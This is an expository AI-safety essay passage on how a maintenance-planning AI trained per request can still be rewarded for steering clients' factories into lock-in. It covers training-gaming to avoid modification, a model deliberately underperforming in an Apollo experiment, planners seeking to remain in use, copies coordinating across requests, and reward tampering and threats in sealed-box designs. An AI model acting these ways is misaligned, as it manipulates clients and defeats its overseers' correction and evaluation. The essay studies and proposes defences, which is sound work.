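With a threshold of −1/2, the filter rejects only lock-in plans that follow an open plan, so it favours open plans. With a threshold of 1/2, it accepts only open plans that follow a lock-in plan.

The threshold of 0 is the dangerous one. At that threshold, a plan passes if it follows a lock-in plan and fails if it follows an open plan, so the result depends on what the previous plan did. This makes no difference if the log comes from one version that ignores its previous plan. But if the log comes from two very different versions, most of the passing records belong to the version that kept its factory easy to maintain, and most of that version's plans are lock-in plans. A new version that imitates the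 passing plans would choose lock-in about 90% of the time.

More generally, if the rate of lock-in varies between factories with mean m and variance v, lock-in plans make up a share m + v/m of the passing plans. Differences between clients could keep v above zero even with a single version, for instance if the planner follows saved notes about what each client did before. A fuller description of the factory would not correct the error here, though it would for a learner that keeps average scores. Every passing record comes after a lock-in plan, so the new version has no examples of a good plan for any other situation.

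A developer might also filter by client and keep all the plans from factories that had a good year. Suppose one version chooses at random between the two kinds of plan, each factory makes ten requests, and the developer keeps the factories with a total score of at least −2.5. About 38% of factories qualify, and lock-in plans make up 63% of their plans. One round of filtering therefore moves the planner from 50% to 63% lock-in plans, even though the plans all came from the same version, because a factory's total includes the later benefits of its earlier plans. Further rounds with the same threshold would raise the share again. The developer has in effect lengthened the incentivized episode to ten requests, even though every record may still consist of one request, one plan and one score.

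Clients could apply this filter without the developer's help. A firm is more likely to publish its maintenance plans after a year with few breakdowns, so a developer who trains on public examples would be training on plans that made the following months easy.

### Choosing releases by a period's results

In release selection, the developer uses the log to decide which version to keep. The developer deploys a new version for a period, compares its average score with the previous version's, and keeps the change if the average rose. The release cycle then has the same role as the interval between comparisons in population-based training. Unlike in population-based training, each version starts with the factories as its predecessor left them, so the first request of every period reflects the predecessor's plans.

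Suppose the factory has used open plans for a long time, at an average of −1/2, and the developer releases a version that always chooses lock-in. Or suppose it has used lock-in plans, at an average of 0, and the developer releases a version that always chooses open plans. The new version's average depends on how many requests it serves before the comparison:

| Requests per release | Lock-in version after open plans (old average −1/2) | Open version after lock-in plans (old average 0) |
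|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 12 | −0.08 | −0.42 |

After one request, the open version does better in both comparisons, and after two, both comparisons are tied. From three requests on, the developer adopts lock-in where it is new and rejects open plans where lock-in is established. A factory that sends one request a month would reach three requests with quarterly releases.

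Per-request refitting between releases would push the planner back toward open plans. But a release also includes choices that refitting doesn't change, such as the model's standing instructions, the scoring formula or the discount factor, and a developer who tunes these by quarterly averages can move the planner toward lock-in. *Performative Power* (2022) studies how far a firm can steer people through its predictions. It distinguishes training on historical data, which it describes as ex-ante optimization, from optimizing the loss after deployment, which trades off learning against steering. A developer can do the first every night and the second every quarter without noticing that they move the planner in different directions.

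### Evidence from systems in use

Online advertising provides a well-documented case of a deployed system that shapes its own inputs. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that placed advertisements beside search results on Microsoft's Bing. For each search, the system estimated how likely users were to click on each advertisement, and combined these estimates with advertisers' bids to decide what to show and at what price. Its choices affected whether users came back, how much advertisers later bid, and what data the developers had to train the next models. Users who saw too many irrelevant advertisements could learn to ignore them or switch to a competitor.

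Bottou and colleagues use statistical methods that mostly treat each page as a separate trial whose outcome does not affect the others. They call this the isolation assumption and warn that it is true only up to a point. Revenue per page could easily rise at the expense of users and advertisers, so they also track other measures, such as how relevant people judge the advertisements to be. In the factory case, a developer would track the range of products as well as the maintenance score.

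The study's time scales suggest that release selection at Bing could pick up the feedback. A single page barely affects a user's satisfaction, but Bottou and colleagues report that the effects become measurable after a few weeks, and comparisons between variants of the system typically ran for a couple of months. The developers could assign users to variants at random, so effects on a user's later behaviour counted toward the variant that caused them. They could not separate advertisers as cleanly, because several advertisers compete in every auction.

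Bottou and colleagues wanted to include the long-run effects, since a search engine needs its users to return. Their method uses data gathered after advertisers have settled on their bids to estimate how a small change in the system's settings would alter the results once the advertisers had adjusted. A learning algorithm could then follow that estimate. In the factory, the corresponding estimate for a small increase in lock-in would be +1/2 per request, whereas a per-request gradient gives −1/2. The method is valuable when the operator wants the feedback, but it would reveal the incentive that a developer of a myopic planner wants to hide.

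The Bing logs also show how easily refitting can go wrong. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the system rated the top ad as likely to attract clicks, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. But when Bottou and colleagues separated the pages by the second ad's own rating, users in both groups clicked on it less often when the top ad was rated highly. They think the most likely reason is that people who are already shopping click more on everything. The hidden cause was the users' intention, but a planner's past choices can distort a log in the same way.

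Evidence about deployed language models is more indirect. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how users' requests after deployment differ from those in the data used to tune the model. It defines this shift to include changes from any cause, so measuring the shift doesn't show how much of it the model caused. None of these studies shows a planner learning to make its later requests easier. Bottou and colleagues document the feedback in a system whose operators wanted to manage it, and Corrêa and colleagues document the implicit reward on tasks that never change.

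*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) isolates the effect of such a loop in a laboratory experiment, though on text rather than plans. In the closed loop, a language model keeps learning from text that its current version writes. In the comparison, a frozen copy of the original model writes all the text, and a separate copy learns from it. Freezing the writer removed 98.3% of the measured harm in a model with 125 million parameters and 98.8% in one with 760 million. The closed loop ended in almost pure repetition. The learner's parameters moved farther from their starting point with the frozen writer than in the closed loop, so the size of the update would have been a poor warning sign.

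The harm in that experiment was degradation, which nobody rewarded and which gave the model no advantage, but the same design would suit a planning service. A frozen version could serve one group of factories while a new version trains on their logs, and a second new version could train on logs from factories it serves itself. If only the planner trained on its own logs drifted toward lock-in, the cause would be the feedback loop, since both new versions share a training method.

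## Why a planner rewarded only within episodes may still aim beyond them

A planner might come to aim beyond its episode even if its developer avoids every process that rewards it for making later requests easier. Suppose each update uses the score of one request, no credit passes between episodes, and nobody selects planners or records by their longer-term results. The score can still reward looking ahead if the grader forecasts a plan's effects months into the future. Even if the score covers only the current request, the planner may generalize from it to a goal that extends further. Correcting the grading would remove the reward for looking ahead, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the time horizon of a goal the planner has already learned.

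### Graders who look ahead

Many plans take longer to produce results than a developer can wait. In Carlsmith's example, a developer wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the developer scores each action immediately by how much profit it seems likely to bring.

Critics of myopic training argue that scoring an action by its predicted long-term effects directly rewards long-range planning. In one of their examples, an AI adds a single feature to a program in each episode, and a human judge scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. If the AI simulates the feature's release to estimate how many users will result, and its estimates agree with the judge's, it will find features that score well, and training will reinforce the simulation. The AI ends up choosing features for their effect on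 user growth long after the episode, even though each episode has only one action and one score.

The same can happen in the factory. Suppose the previous plan was open, and the grader adds a forecast of next month's maintenance score to this month's, expecting an open plan next month:

| What the grader counts | Open plan | Lock-in plan |
|---|---|---|
| This month's maintenance | −1/2 | −1 |
| This month's and next month's maintenance | −1 | −1/2 |
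| Both months, minus 3/4 for lost products | −1 | −5/4 |

Once the score includes the forecast, lock-in plans lead by half a point. The expected REINFORCE update changes from −1/2 to +1/2, with the discount factor still at 0 and the episode still one request long. (The bottom row shows the effect of a grader who also counts the products that the factory can no longer make.)

Mathematically, a far-sighted score can replace a far-sighted algorithm. Let M(s, a) be the score a grader gives plan a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. For any discount factor γ below 1, M is also the best achievable long-run value under the reward

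R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

A far-sighted learner trained on R therefore has the same best policy as a myopic learner trained on M. If M is this month's maintenance score, R subtracts γ more points from a lock-in plan than from an open one, which cancels the discounted value of the easier next request. But if the grader scores plans by their long-run value at γ = 0.9, lock-in plans score 0.4 points higher, and a myopic learner will choose them. R may have to depend on the plan itself, so a reward based only on outcomes can't always reproduce M.

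Grading with foresight is difficult. To train a Go program this way, somebody would have to judge the value of each move as it was played, whereas ordinary training requires only the result of the game. This also limits what the planner can learn. If a rebuilding programme takes six requests and its early steps are useless alone, the planner gets credit for them only if the grader can foresee the rest. But a grader good enough to teach a planner complicated six-month repairs may also be good enough to reward a six-month programme of lock-in. Dividing the programme into single requests doesn't prevent this, because the grader's forecast for each request includes the later steps.

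A developer could instead give each plan a provisional score and revise it once the results are in. If the March outcome changes the score of January's plan and training uses the revised score, the incentivized episode extends to March. Scoring the plan on a forecast of the March outcome doesn't extend the episode, because Carlsmith's definition excludes predictions. But *Scheming AIs* acknowledges that a perfect forecast could produce the same updates as waiting for the outcome. A short incentivized episode therefore offers little reassurance if the grader's forecasts are good.

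### When foresight becomes steering

Clients often want a planner to look ahead. An owner who asks for a pump repair cares whether the pump still works next month, and a grader who ignored next month would reward the cheapest patch. The forecast favours both a sound repair and lock-in because both raise the later maintenance score. It wrongly favours lock-in because it omits the lost products. If those are counted at three quarters of a point, the open plan scores higher again.

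One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the client would value the predicted benefit if nobody scored the next request. A working pump is valuable either way. A fault that moves into a category the score doesn't measure makes the next request easier to score well on, but doesn't benefit the owner. Lock-in is less clear because lower maintenance costs are a real benefit, and the owner must decide whether they justify the narrower range of products.

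Carlsmith points out that a grader relying on forecasts may be able to tell that a company will probably succeed in three years, but not whether its success will cause widespread harm to others. Waiting three years could reveal both. In the factory, next month's maintenance is fairly easy to predict, but the value of a product that the market may want in five years is not. A far-sighted grader may therefore give lock-in credit for its predictable benefit and overlook its uncertain cost.

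The planner may also learn to predict the grader instead of the factory. If the grader overrates simplified factories, plans that exploit this error will outscore plans that work. Carlsmith thinks this needn't happen if the grader is accurate enough and hard to manipulate, because a planner that aims directly at the long-term result will then score at least as well as one that spends effort on the grader. Developers can also use far-sighted grading deliberately. Filan (2025), introducing an interview about *MONA*, describes its method as optimizing actions myopically against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. Much of what the planner learns then depends on what the human looks for.

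The best experimental evidence that grading can undo myopia is still Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, in which scoring the first step by its later result brought the unwanted behaviour back. The experiment involves only later steps of the same task, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly a human forecast would affect a client's next request.

### Advice conditional on acceptance

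Drexler's proposal for advice addresses another way a planner can gain from influencing the world. If developers optimize advice for its actual results, the system benefits from getting the client to accept the advice. Drexler expects such a system to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to encourage acceptance. He therefore proposes optimizing advice for the results it would have if accepted.

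Let A(x) be the probability that the client accepts advice x, V(x) the result if the client accepts, and V₀ the result otherwise. Optimizing for results means maximizing

A(x)V(x) + [1 − A(x)]V₀.

Drexler's objective is V(x) alone, the plan's value if the client accepts it. Suppose a plan would improve the factory's score by one point over doing nothing. A more persuasive presentation that raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to 90% adds 0.3 points to the first objective and nothing to Drexler's, so under Drexler's the system has no reason to exaggerate the plan's benefits.

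The system's gain from lock-in depends on what V includes. If V is only this month's maintenance score, an open plan is better. If V also includes next month's score, an accepted lock-in plan is better by half a point, and conditioning on acceptance does not change this. Drexler's proposal removes the gain from persuading the client but leaves any gain from changing later tasks.

The proposal also requires the developer to estimate V carefully. Suppose an earlier plan simplified half the factories, and an open plan scores 1/2 in those and −1/2 in the rest. If every owner accepts, the average is 0. If the presentation deters the owners of the difficult factories, the average among accepted plans rises to 1/2, although the plan works no better in any factory. Drexler's argument that a result's value doesn't depend on the probability of acceptance holds for a given factory in a given condition.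 But a developer who averages the scores of accepted plans could reward the planner for driving away difficult clients, much as the news recommender could gain by driving away unpredictable readers.

### Goals without an end date

Suppose the grader counts only this month's maintenance. Training then never rewards the planner for a better next month, but it must still produce some goal or set of habits, and those may extend beyond this month.

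One reason a planner might aim beyond its episode is that goals without time limits are simpler. "Keep maintenance scores high" is shorter than "keep maintenance scores high until this request closes", and a learning process that favours simple solutions may settle on the shorter goal. Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits by default, so making a model indifferent to what happens after some point may take extra work. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might still care whether the problem gets solved after that time.

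However, a goal can be limited to the episode without mentioning time. Carlsmith's example is a model that aims to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to. Similarly, a planner might aim to produce a schedule that meets the stated requirements, a goal at least as simple as getting high scores forever. Carlsmith gives simplicity arguments little independent weight. He also doubts that "five minutes" is much simpler than "a month", so simplicity alone doesn't explain why training on longer episodes should lead to indefinite goals.

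In the 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, Hubinger also pointed out that standard reinforcement learning discounts between steps within an episode but has no discount between episodes. An agent whose actions in one episode affect the next might naturally apply its usual discounting across the boundary. Suppose a maintenance request involves a series of decisions, and a lock-in plan brings its benefit 20 decisions after the planner chooses it. At a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the planner would value the later point at about 0.82, more than the half point that lock-in loses immediately. At 0.95, it would value that point at about 0.36 and choose the open plan.

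Wei Dai suggested also setting the discount factor between steps to 0. This is possible for a planner that makes one choice per request. But a language model that writes a plan token by token is usually scored after the last token, so a discount factor of 0 would give the earlier tokens no credit. Such training commonly needs a long horizon within the plan, and Occamy's recipe, for example, sets the factor to 1. The model could carry that horizon into the next request.

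Wei Dai's main objection, that gradient descent should remove far-sightedness because it lowers the current score, holds only if training includes choices where looking ahead loses points. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins that learns the goal of getting as many as possible over all time. During training, this model may score exactly as well as one that aims only for coins in the current episode, because it hasn't learned that other episodes exist or has few chances to give up coins now for more later. Gradient descent then doesn't favor either goal over the other.

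A maintenance planner could have the same history. If most training requests are like the pump repair, the best plan for this month is also the best for next month, and a planner that cares about both months loses nothing on them. Suppose one request in a thousand offers a lock-in plan. A planner that always takes it loses half a point each time, or 0.0005 points per request on average. Training still pushes against the behaviour, but weakly, and random variation in other scores may hide the effect for a long time.

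Even if training regularly includes opportunities for lock-in, it leaves small weights on the next request largely unchanged. If a client later offers a way to simplify the plant that loses only a tenth of a point, a planner that gives the next request a weight of 0.4 will take it. To rule this out, training would have to include opportunities that lose few points as well as ones that lose many. Training can include these opportunities even if the simulator resets after each request, because a planner that gives up points for a future that never arrives still gets the lower score.

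An episode is a stretch of calendar time, but Carlsmith expects that a model may think in simulated steps, tokens, or actions, especially before it understands how its training works. If the simulator runs each plan for twelve months and scores the whole year, the planner might learn to look twelve months ahead. When it then works for a factory that sends a request every month, that horizon also covers the next eleven requests. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about the unit of time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal that stays within the episode has to end at a particular point in calendar time.

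An opposing view holds that if no reward depends on how a model behaves across episodes, nothing in training would teach the model to respond to episode boundaries, any more than to an arbitrary pattern in its inputs. On this view, rewards strengthen the tendencies that led to them, and those tendencies persist largely unchanged. A planner rewarded for keeping machines in good order would keep doing so in later requests, without tracking where its episode ends.

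This view weakens the arguments from simplicity and discounting, which both assume the planner has a goal whose duration must be specified. It doesn't show that the planner will be myopic, though, since nothing in particular makes a model stop at a boundary it doesn't represent. The outcome depends on what the rewarded tendencies respond to. A tendency to keep machines working would leave the factory flexible, while a tendency to reduce the number of machine types wouldn't. If training includes lock-in plans, it also provides relevant feedback, because each of those plans receives a lower score even though no score measures its later effects.

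### Gaming the training

Carlsmith divides beyond-episode goals by whether they arise independently of training-gaming. A training-gamer understands how its training works and tries to score well on the episode, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The gold-coin goal arises independently because it forms by happening to earn good scores, and only afterwards might the model realize that scoring well in training would advance that goal. A goal could also arise independently after the model understands its training, as in Carlsmith's example of a scientific AI that gradually develops a wish to understand as much of the universe as it can.

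In the other case, the goal forms because it leads to gaming. Suppose a planner prefers tidy schedules and sometimes gives up points for them. Training could correct this preference or extend it into a goal of keeping schedules tidy for years to come. If a planner with that longer-term goal understood its training, it might produce the plans the grader rewards now, to avoid modification and make tidy schedules later. This would raise its scores, so gradient descent could favour the longer-term goal.

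To give the planner a long-term goal, training needs a path of small changes that each raise the score. Extending its preference from one month to two wouldn't help if two months is too short for the planner to benefit from gaming. Carlsmith compares the task to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family into a person devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a very high-dimensional space are unreliable, and people once thought that eyes couldn't evolve. Training might more easily strengthen a weak long-term drive that the planner already has among others, because doing so improves the score.

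Tests for long-term goals may be less reliable once a model understands its training. Before then, a developer can offer it a choice between points now and more points later, and train against choosing the later points. Afterwards, a planner with a long-term goal might choose the open plan because it recognizes the test. Its record would then consist entirely of open plans, like a myopic planner's. *Scheming AIs* estimates a probability of about 25% that a model performs well in training substantially as a strategy for gaining power. This assumes that the model is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and learned from varied long tasks through ordinary methods. The figure is a personal estimate, and it concerns power-seeking rather than easier maintenance.

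Training a model for long-term goals probably raises the risk. Carlsmith concludes that it makes beyond-episode goals more likely, whether the developer uses long episodes or short ones scored with the long term in mind. Such training would give models more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He also suspects, with much less confidence, that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

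*Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that a long-term goal is at a disadvantage in training because a model with one needs extra reasoning to conclude that it should score well for now. If that reasoning never changes the model's behaviour, training may not preserve the goal. The result could be a model that seeks high reward, or one that seeks to remain in use. A planner that seeks to remain in use can still favour lock-in plans, even if it cares nothing for the factory's future, because it does better with them when the developer compares releases by their averages over a quarter.

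A reward-seeking planner's horizon also depends on what it believes counts as an episode. If it treats each request as an episode, it should choose open plans. If it treats a year-long contract as one, it has a reason to choose lock-in, whatever unit the developer used in training. Redwood Research adds that short-term goals may give way to long-term ones when a model reflects on its aims, partly because a model that wants something like maximum current reward has little reason to preserve that goal for the future. Memory shared between requests could then spread the change. Carlsmith is more sceptical that reflection has this effect, since many people never systematize their goals, and many who do still choose short-term ones.

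### Cooperation between successive copies

A planner could choose lock-in plans without caring about later requests. Suppose it wants only a high score on the current request and doesn't know which plan came before. It believes that an almost identical copy wrote that plan, and reasons that if it chooses lock-in now, its predecessor probably did too. It then expects a score of 0 if it chooses lock-in and −1/2 if it chooses an open plan, so it prefers lock-in. If every copy reasons this way, each makes the next one's task easier, and from the outside they look like a single planner with a long-term aim.

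Lock-in looks better to the planner if choosing it adds more than 1/2 to the estimated probability that the previous plan was lock-in. Pooled averages favour lock-in above the same threshold, but here the planner treats its own decision as evidence about the past instead of averaging old scores. If the request reveals the previous plan, the decision provides no further evidence about it.

Per-request gradient training works against this reasoning because its expected update favours open plans whichever plan came before. *Scheming AIs* compares policy gradients to causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects and ignores what it indicates about events already settled. The training pressure would be weaker if helping the next copy barely reduced the planner's reward. A planner that first reasoned this way after deployment would go uncorrected until the developer trained it again.

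### What experiments have measured

Recent experiments on horizons mostly test whether a model can succeed at longer tasks, not whether it aims at later results. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines when a policy trained to reach nearby goals will also do better at distant ones. It proves, under certain assumptions, that this happens if the policy is invariant to planning, meaning that it reaches a distant goal about as often without waypoints as with them. Such a planner could be better at carrying out long programmes after short training, but someone still gives it the distant goal.

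Transfer from short tasks to longer ones can also fail badly. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on four-step workflows. The model completed all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Models of the same size could learn the longer workflows when trained on them separately, completing all 20 eight-step tasks and 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. This suggests that some planners trained on short tasks would be poor at carrying out long schemes, though they might still have long-term aims. The experiment didn't test whether larger models transfer better.

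Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, have come closer to measuring motives. They trained models on invented documents about what graders and other authorities prefer, then measured how the models' behaviour changed. Their post *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports that training that rewards exploiting flaws in a task's scoring can make a model more sensitive to what graders want. But all their results fit both a model that wants to please the grader as an end in itself and one that wants to please the grader to achieve a later goal. They think the first better describes current models.

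To separate the two, they propose changing what a model believes about the graders' power over its long-term goals. The developer of a planning service could use this method for the test in which another firm takes over maintenance. Instead of announcing the takeover in a request, the developer would train one copy of the planner to believe it will happen and another to believe it won't. But when the Apollo researchers tried to teach a model called Kimi K2.5 that high test scores would lead developers to erase some of its abilities, it sometimes concluded that this had already happened and deliberately did badly to match. A planner could similarly misread the news about the next request, so the developer would also have to check what each copy believes.

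## Ways to keep effects on later requests out of training

Lock-in raises a planner's scores because the planner that simplified a factory usually receives that factory's next request. A developer can prevent this by sending the next request to a different planner, training only on plans that nobody carries out, fixing each score before the plan takes effect, or resetting the factory after every plan. These measures block different mechanisms, so a developer who also selects planners or releases based on their results may need more than one.

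### Moving planners between clients

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the same environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step. At step t, learner i works in copy (i + t) mod N, where "mod N" means the count returns to 0 after N − 1. With three planners and three factories, planner 0 would serve factories 1, 2 and 0 in turn, then repeat the cycle. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no planner serves the same factory twice in that interval.

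In the earlier comparison of two planners over ten requests, the planner that always chose open plans scored −5 in total, and the planner that always chose lock-in plans scored −1. If the developer swaps their factories after every request, then from the second request on, the open planner takes over a factory that the other planner has just made easier, and its total rises to 4. The lock-in planner takes over a factory after an open plan and scores −1 every time, for a total of −10. The two totals still add up to −6, but the benefit of each lock-in plan now goes to the competitor.

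The same holds in a large, fully mixed population. If a share q of the planners choose lock-in plans, each planner has probability q of coming after a lock-in plan. Lock-in planners then average q − 1 and open planners q − 1/2, so open planners always score half a point higher on average. Even if 90% of planners choose lock-in, they average −0.1 while open planners average 0.4, and an outer loop would copy the open planners.

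Swapping planners also helps a learner that keeps an average score for each kind of plan. If another planner chose the previous plan independently, each average includes the same share of points inherited from that plan.

In their two toy problems, which they call unit tests, Krueger and colleagues found that swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. It also worked with REINFORCE as the outer loop. Their Q-learner mostly chose the equivalent of lock-in in 10 of 30 runs without swapping and in none with it. Swapping was less effective with small populations and short intervals. With 10 learners and a comparison after every step, the learners still chose the equivalent of lock-in up to 20% of the time.

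Krueger and colleagues don't explain the exception, but the fixed rotation may contribute to it. Under their rule, planner i always enters the factory that planner i + 1 has just left, so the population is not really mixed. Suppose planners 0 to 4 choose lock-in plans and planners 5 to 9 choose open plans. Planners 0 to 3 follow lock-in plans and score 0, while planner 4 follows an open plan and scores −1. Planners 5 to 8 follow open plans and score −1/2, while planner 9 follows a lock-in plan and scores 1/2. The lock-in planners average −0.2 and the open planners −0.3. If the outer loop replaces the worst two planners with copies of the best two, it removes and adds one planner of each kind, so lock-in does not decline in that round. A random arrangement of five lock-in and five open planners would form two unbroken blocks only about 4% of the time, and a large population would almost never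 do so. Drawing a new random order at every step would prevent the blocks from lasting.

Swapping did not work on the simulated news site. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning worse. The 20 copies of the site began with identical users but developed differently, so a swapped recommender that had adapted to one audience had to serve another. Krueger and colleagues think the best behaviour may have differed from copy to copy.

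Clients of a planning service differ from the beginning, so a planner that has learned a bakery's machines may be of little use to a steelworks. A client also may not want a new planner every month. A developer could rotate planners only among similar clients, such as the plants of one company, but the group has to be large enough. If a rebuilt production line stays easier to maintain for twelve requests and only six planners rotate, each planner returns in time to benefit from its own rebuilding. The factories must also not affect one another, as they might if they competed for the same spare parts. Notes that stay with a factory can bring back the correlation, because a planner that tends to repeat the plan in the notes will choose lock-in mostly where the last planner did.

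A more basic limitation is that many services use one model for all their clients. Swapping copies of that model between factories changes nothing, because the planner that inherits an altered factory is the same one that altered it. If the developer replaces an open version with a lock-in version everywhere, the average still rises from −1/2 toward 0, however often the developer swaps the copies. Context swapping therefore protects comparisons between planners that run at the same time, including A/B tests, but not comparisons between successive releases.

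### Training on plans that nobody uses

In Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the plans used for training never reach a factory. Wei Dai explains that it is essentially the same idea as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, applied to machine learning. The service writes a plan for every request before a random draw decides whether the request is for use or for training. If it is for use, the client receives the plan and the developer does not train on it. If it is for training, a protected system stores the plan where nobody can read it. People then answer the same request, and a simple automatic measure compares the two answers. The client can still carry out the human answer.

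Training only on plans that nobody reads cuts the causal path from a scored plan to any later request. An unread lock-in plan cannot simplify a factory, so it cannot earn a point on a later request. It also cannot influence the human answer used to score it, which matters for predictions that come true because people believe them. Plans that clients use still change their factories, but these plans produce no training updates.

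The draw also has to be unpredictable. The service writes its plan before the draw, so it cannot behave well only on the requests selected for training. That is an advantage over an ordinary test, which a sophisticated planner might recognise. The guarantee is statistical, though, and rare opportunities remain rare in training. If one request in a thousand offers a lock-in plan and the developer trains on 1% of requests, only about one request in 100,000 will both offer such a plan and be used for training.

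The developer cannot score an unused plan by its results, because it has none. If nobody follows a repair schedule, nobody learns whether it would have prevented a breakdown. The developer can instead score the plan by its similarity to a human plan, but the service then learns to plan as those people do, including any preference they have for simplified factories. Simulating the plan's results would require a simulator good enough to replace experience, and a simulation that included the next request would reward lock-in again. The developer must also pay for the human plans. A service that trains on 1% of its 10,000 yearly requests needs 100 expert plans a year.

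Comparing versions by their training scores can reveal the incentive again. Suppose each version serves its own factories for a year. A version that always chooses lock-in has nearly all its plans carried out, so nearly all the requests drawn for its training describe simplified factories. Human plans for such factories are probably easier to match, so the lock-in version may score better. The developer can avoid this by giving every version the same training requests. This is easy here because any number of versions can answer the same request if nobody uses their answers.

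A commenter on Wei Dai's post described another gap, which appears when several groups use such systems without coordinating. If one group withholds its own system's output on a training request, other systems' outputs can still influence the answer people give. The systems then learn from one another and may eventually learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. The commenter's example was a widely trusted forecast that a company's shares will fall, which makes them fall. Wei Dai found the concern vaguely plausible and asked for a more specific case, but the discussion did not produce a worked-out model.

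A planning service could have the same problem with only one system. The experts who write the human answers may have read hundreds of the service's other plans, since clients use 99% of them. If those plans have convinced the experts that simplified factories are good practice, they will write similar plans, and training will strengthen the service's tendency to simplify. For competing services, a possible fix based on the commenter's account is a shared random draw, so that all of them withhold their plans on the same requests. The experts could still be influenced by plans they had read before.

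A model could also tamper with the comparison itself. Wei Dai originally argued that a secure, simple measure of similarity would rule out tampering with the score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that a physical computer calculates the score and that the system's output could affect that computer. A model that optimizes for matching the human answer behaves the same as one that optimizes for a reported match until tampering becomes possible. Wei Dai changed his mind about how far supervised training solves the problem. He concluded that the developer needs a model that acts as if it had no influence on the human answer even when it does, and he called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

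### Sealing the episode

Keeping a plan inside a sealed room until its score is final would also prevent its effects on later requests from counting toward that score. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. A computer and a human operator share a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. The computer prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives scores between 0 and 1. The episode ends as soon as the operator presses the button that opens the door, and every remaining step scores 0. All the episode's scores are therefore final before the operator can act outside the room on anything BoMAI wrote.

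BoMAI chooses the actions with the highest expected score for the current episode, so acting on the outside world cannot help it. That argument assumes its model of the world is correct. BoMAI has to learn how the world produces its scores, and it might learn a model in which the score that counts is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this mistaken model fits everything BoMAI has seen as well as the correct one does. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

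Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI initially favor world models that use less memory during an episode. Each candidate model has ℓ cells of memory for predicting events during an episode and unlimited memory for the time between episodes. Before BoMAI sees any data, a model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies the weight by β. A model that follows both the room and the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that follows only the room. They assume this is true of every sufficiently accurate model that would make outside influence look useful. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

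They also prove that BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn more from it, and this probability falls to 0 over time. The proof requires the true world and the mentor's true behaviour to be among the possibilities BoMAI considers.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The empirical support for the memory assumption is indirect. Among programs with above-median results on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. The theorem also applies only in the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the result and offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before then. According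 to these arguments, BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

A planning service needs the guarantee to hold even when its plans are carried out, and BoMAI's design partly allows for this. Between episodes, the operator can leave, change the outside world, and return with a request that reflects the changes. An earlier plan may therefore make a later request easier, but the earlier episode's scores cannot include that benefit, so BoMAI still has no reason to choose lock-in for that purpose.

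The guarantee fails if the developer waits for the plan's results before scoring it, because the door must then open before the score is final, and the outside world can affect the score. If the operator instead scores the plan inside the room, the score depends on how convincing the plan looks. Cohen and colleagues accept this weakness and suggest using later episodes to ask for the best objections to a proposal, which would make the operators better judges.

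They also consider whether BoMAI might try to get a high score by threatening the operator with harm in the outside world. They don't regard this as extremely dangerous, partly because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving. This reason is weaker for a planning service, because its clients intend to act on its output.

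BoMAI also differs in that its objective is built into its algorithm rather than learned in training. It calculates which actions maximize the current episode's score. A neural network in the same room might still learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. Training in the room would not reward that goal, but the theorem would not apply to the network.

### Approving plans before anyone carries them out

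A developer can use the same principle without a sealed room by having someone judge each plan in advance and never revising the score. Farquhar and colleagues do this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which scores each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Training treats each step as a separate episode, so the model gets credit for later benefits only if the overseer expects them.

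For a maintenance service, an engineer would read each plan and approve or reject it before the factory acted on it. This keeps the plan's actual later results out of training, but an engineer who considers only the next maintenance score can still reward lock-in.

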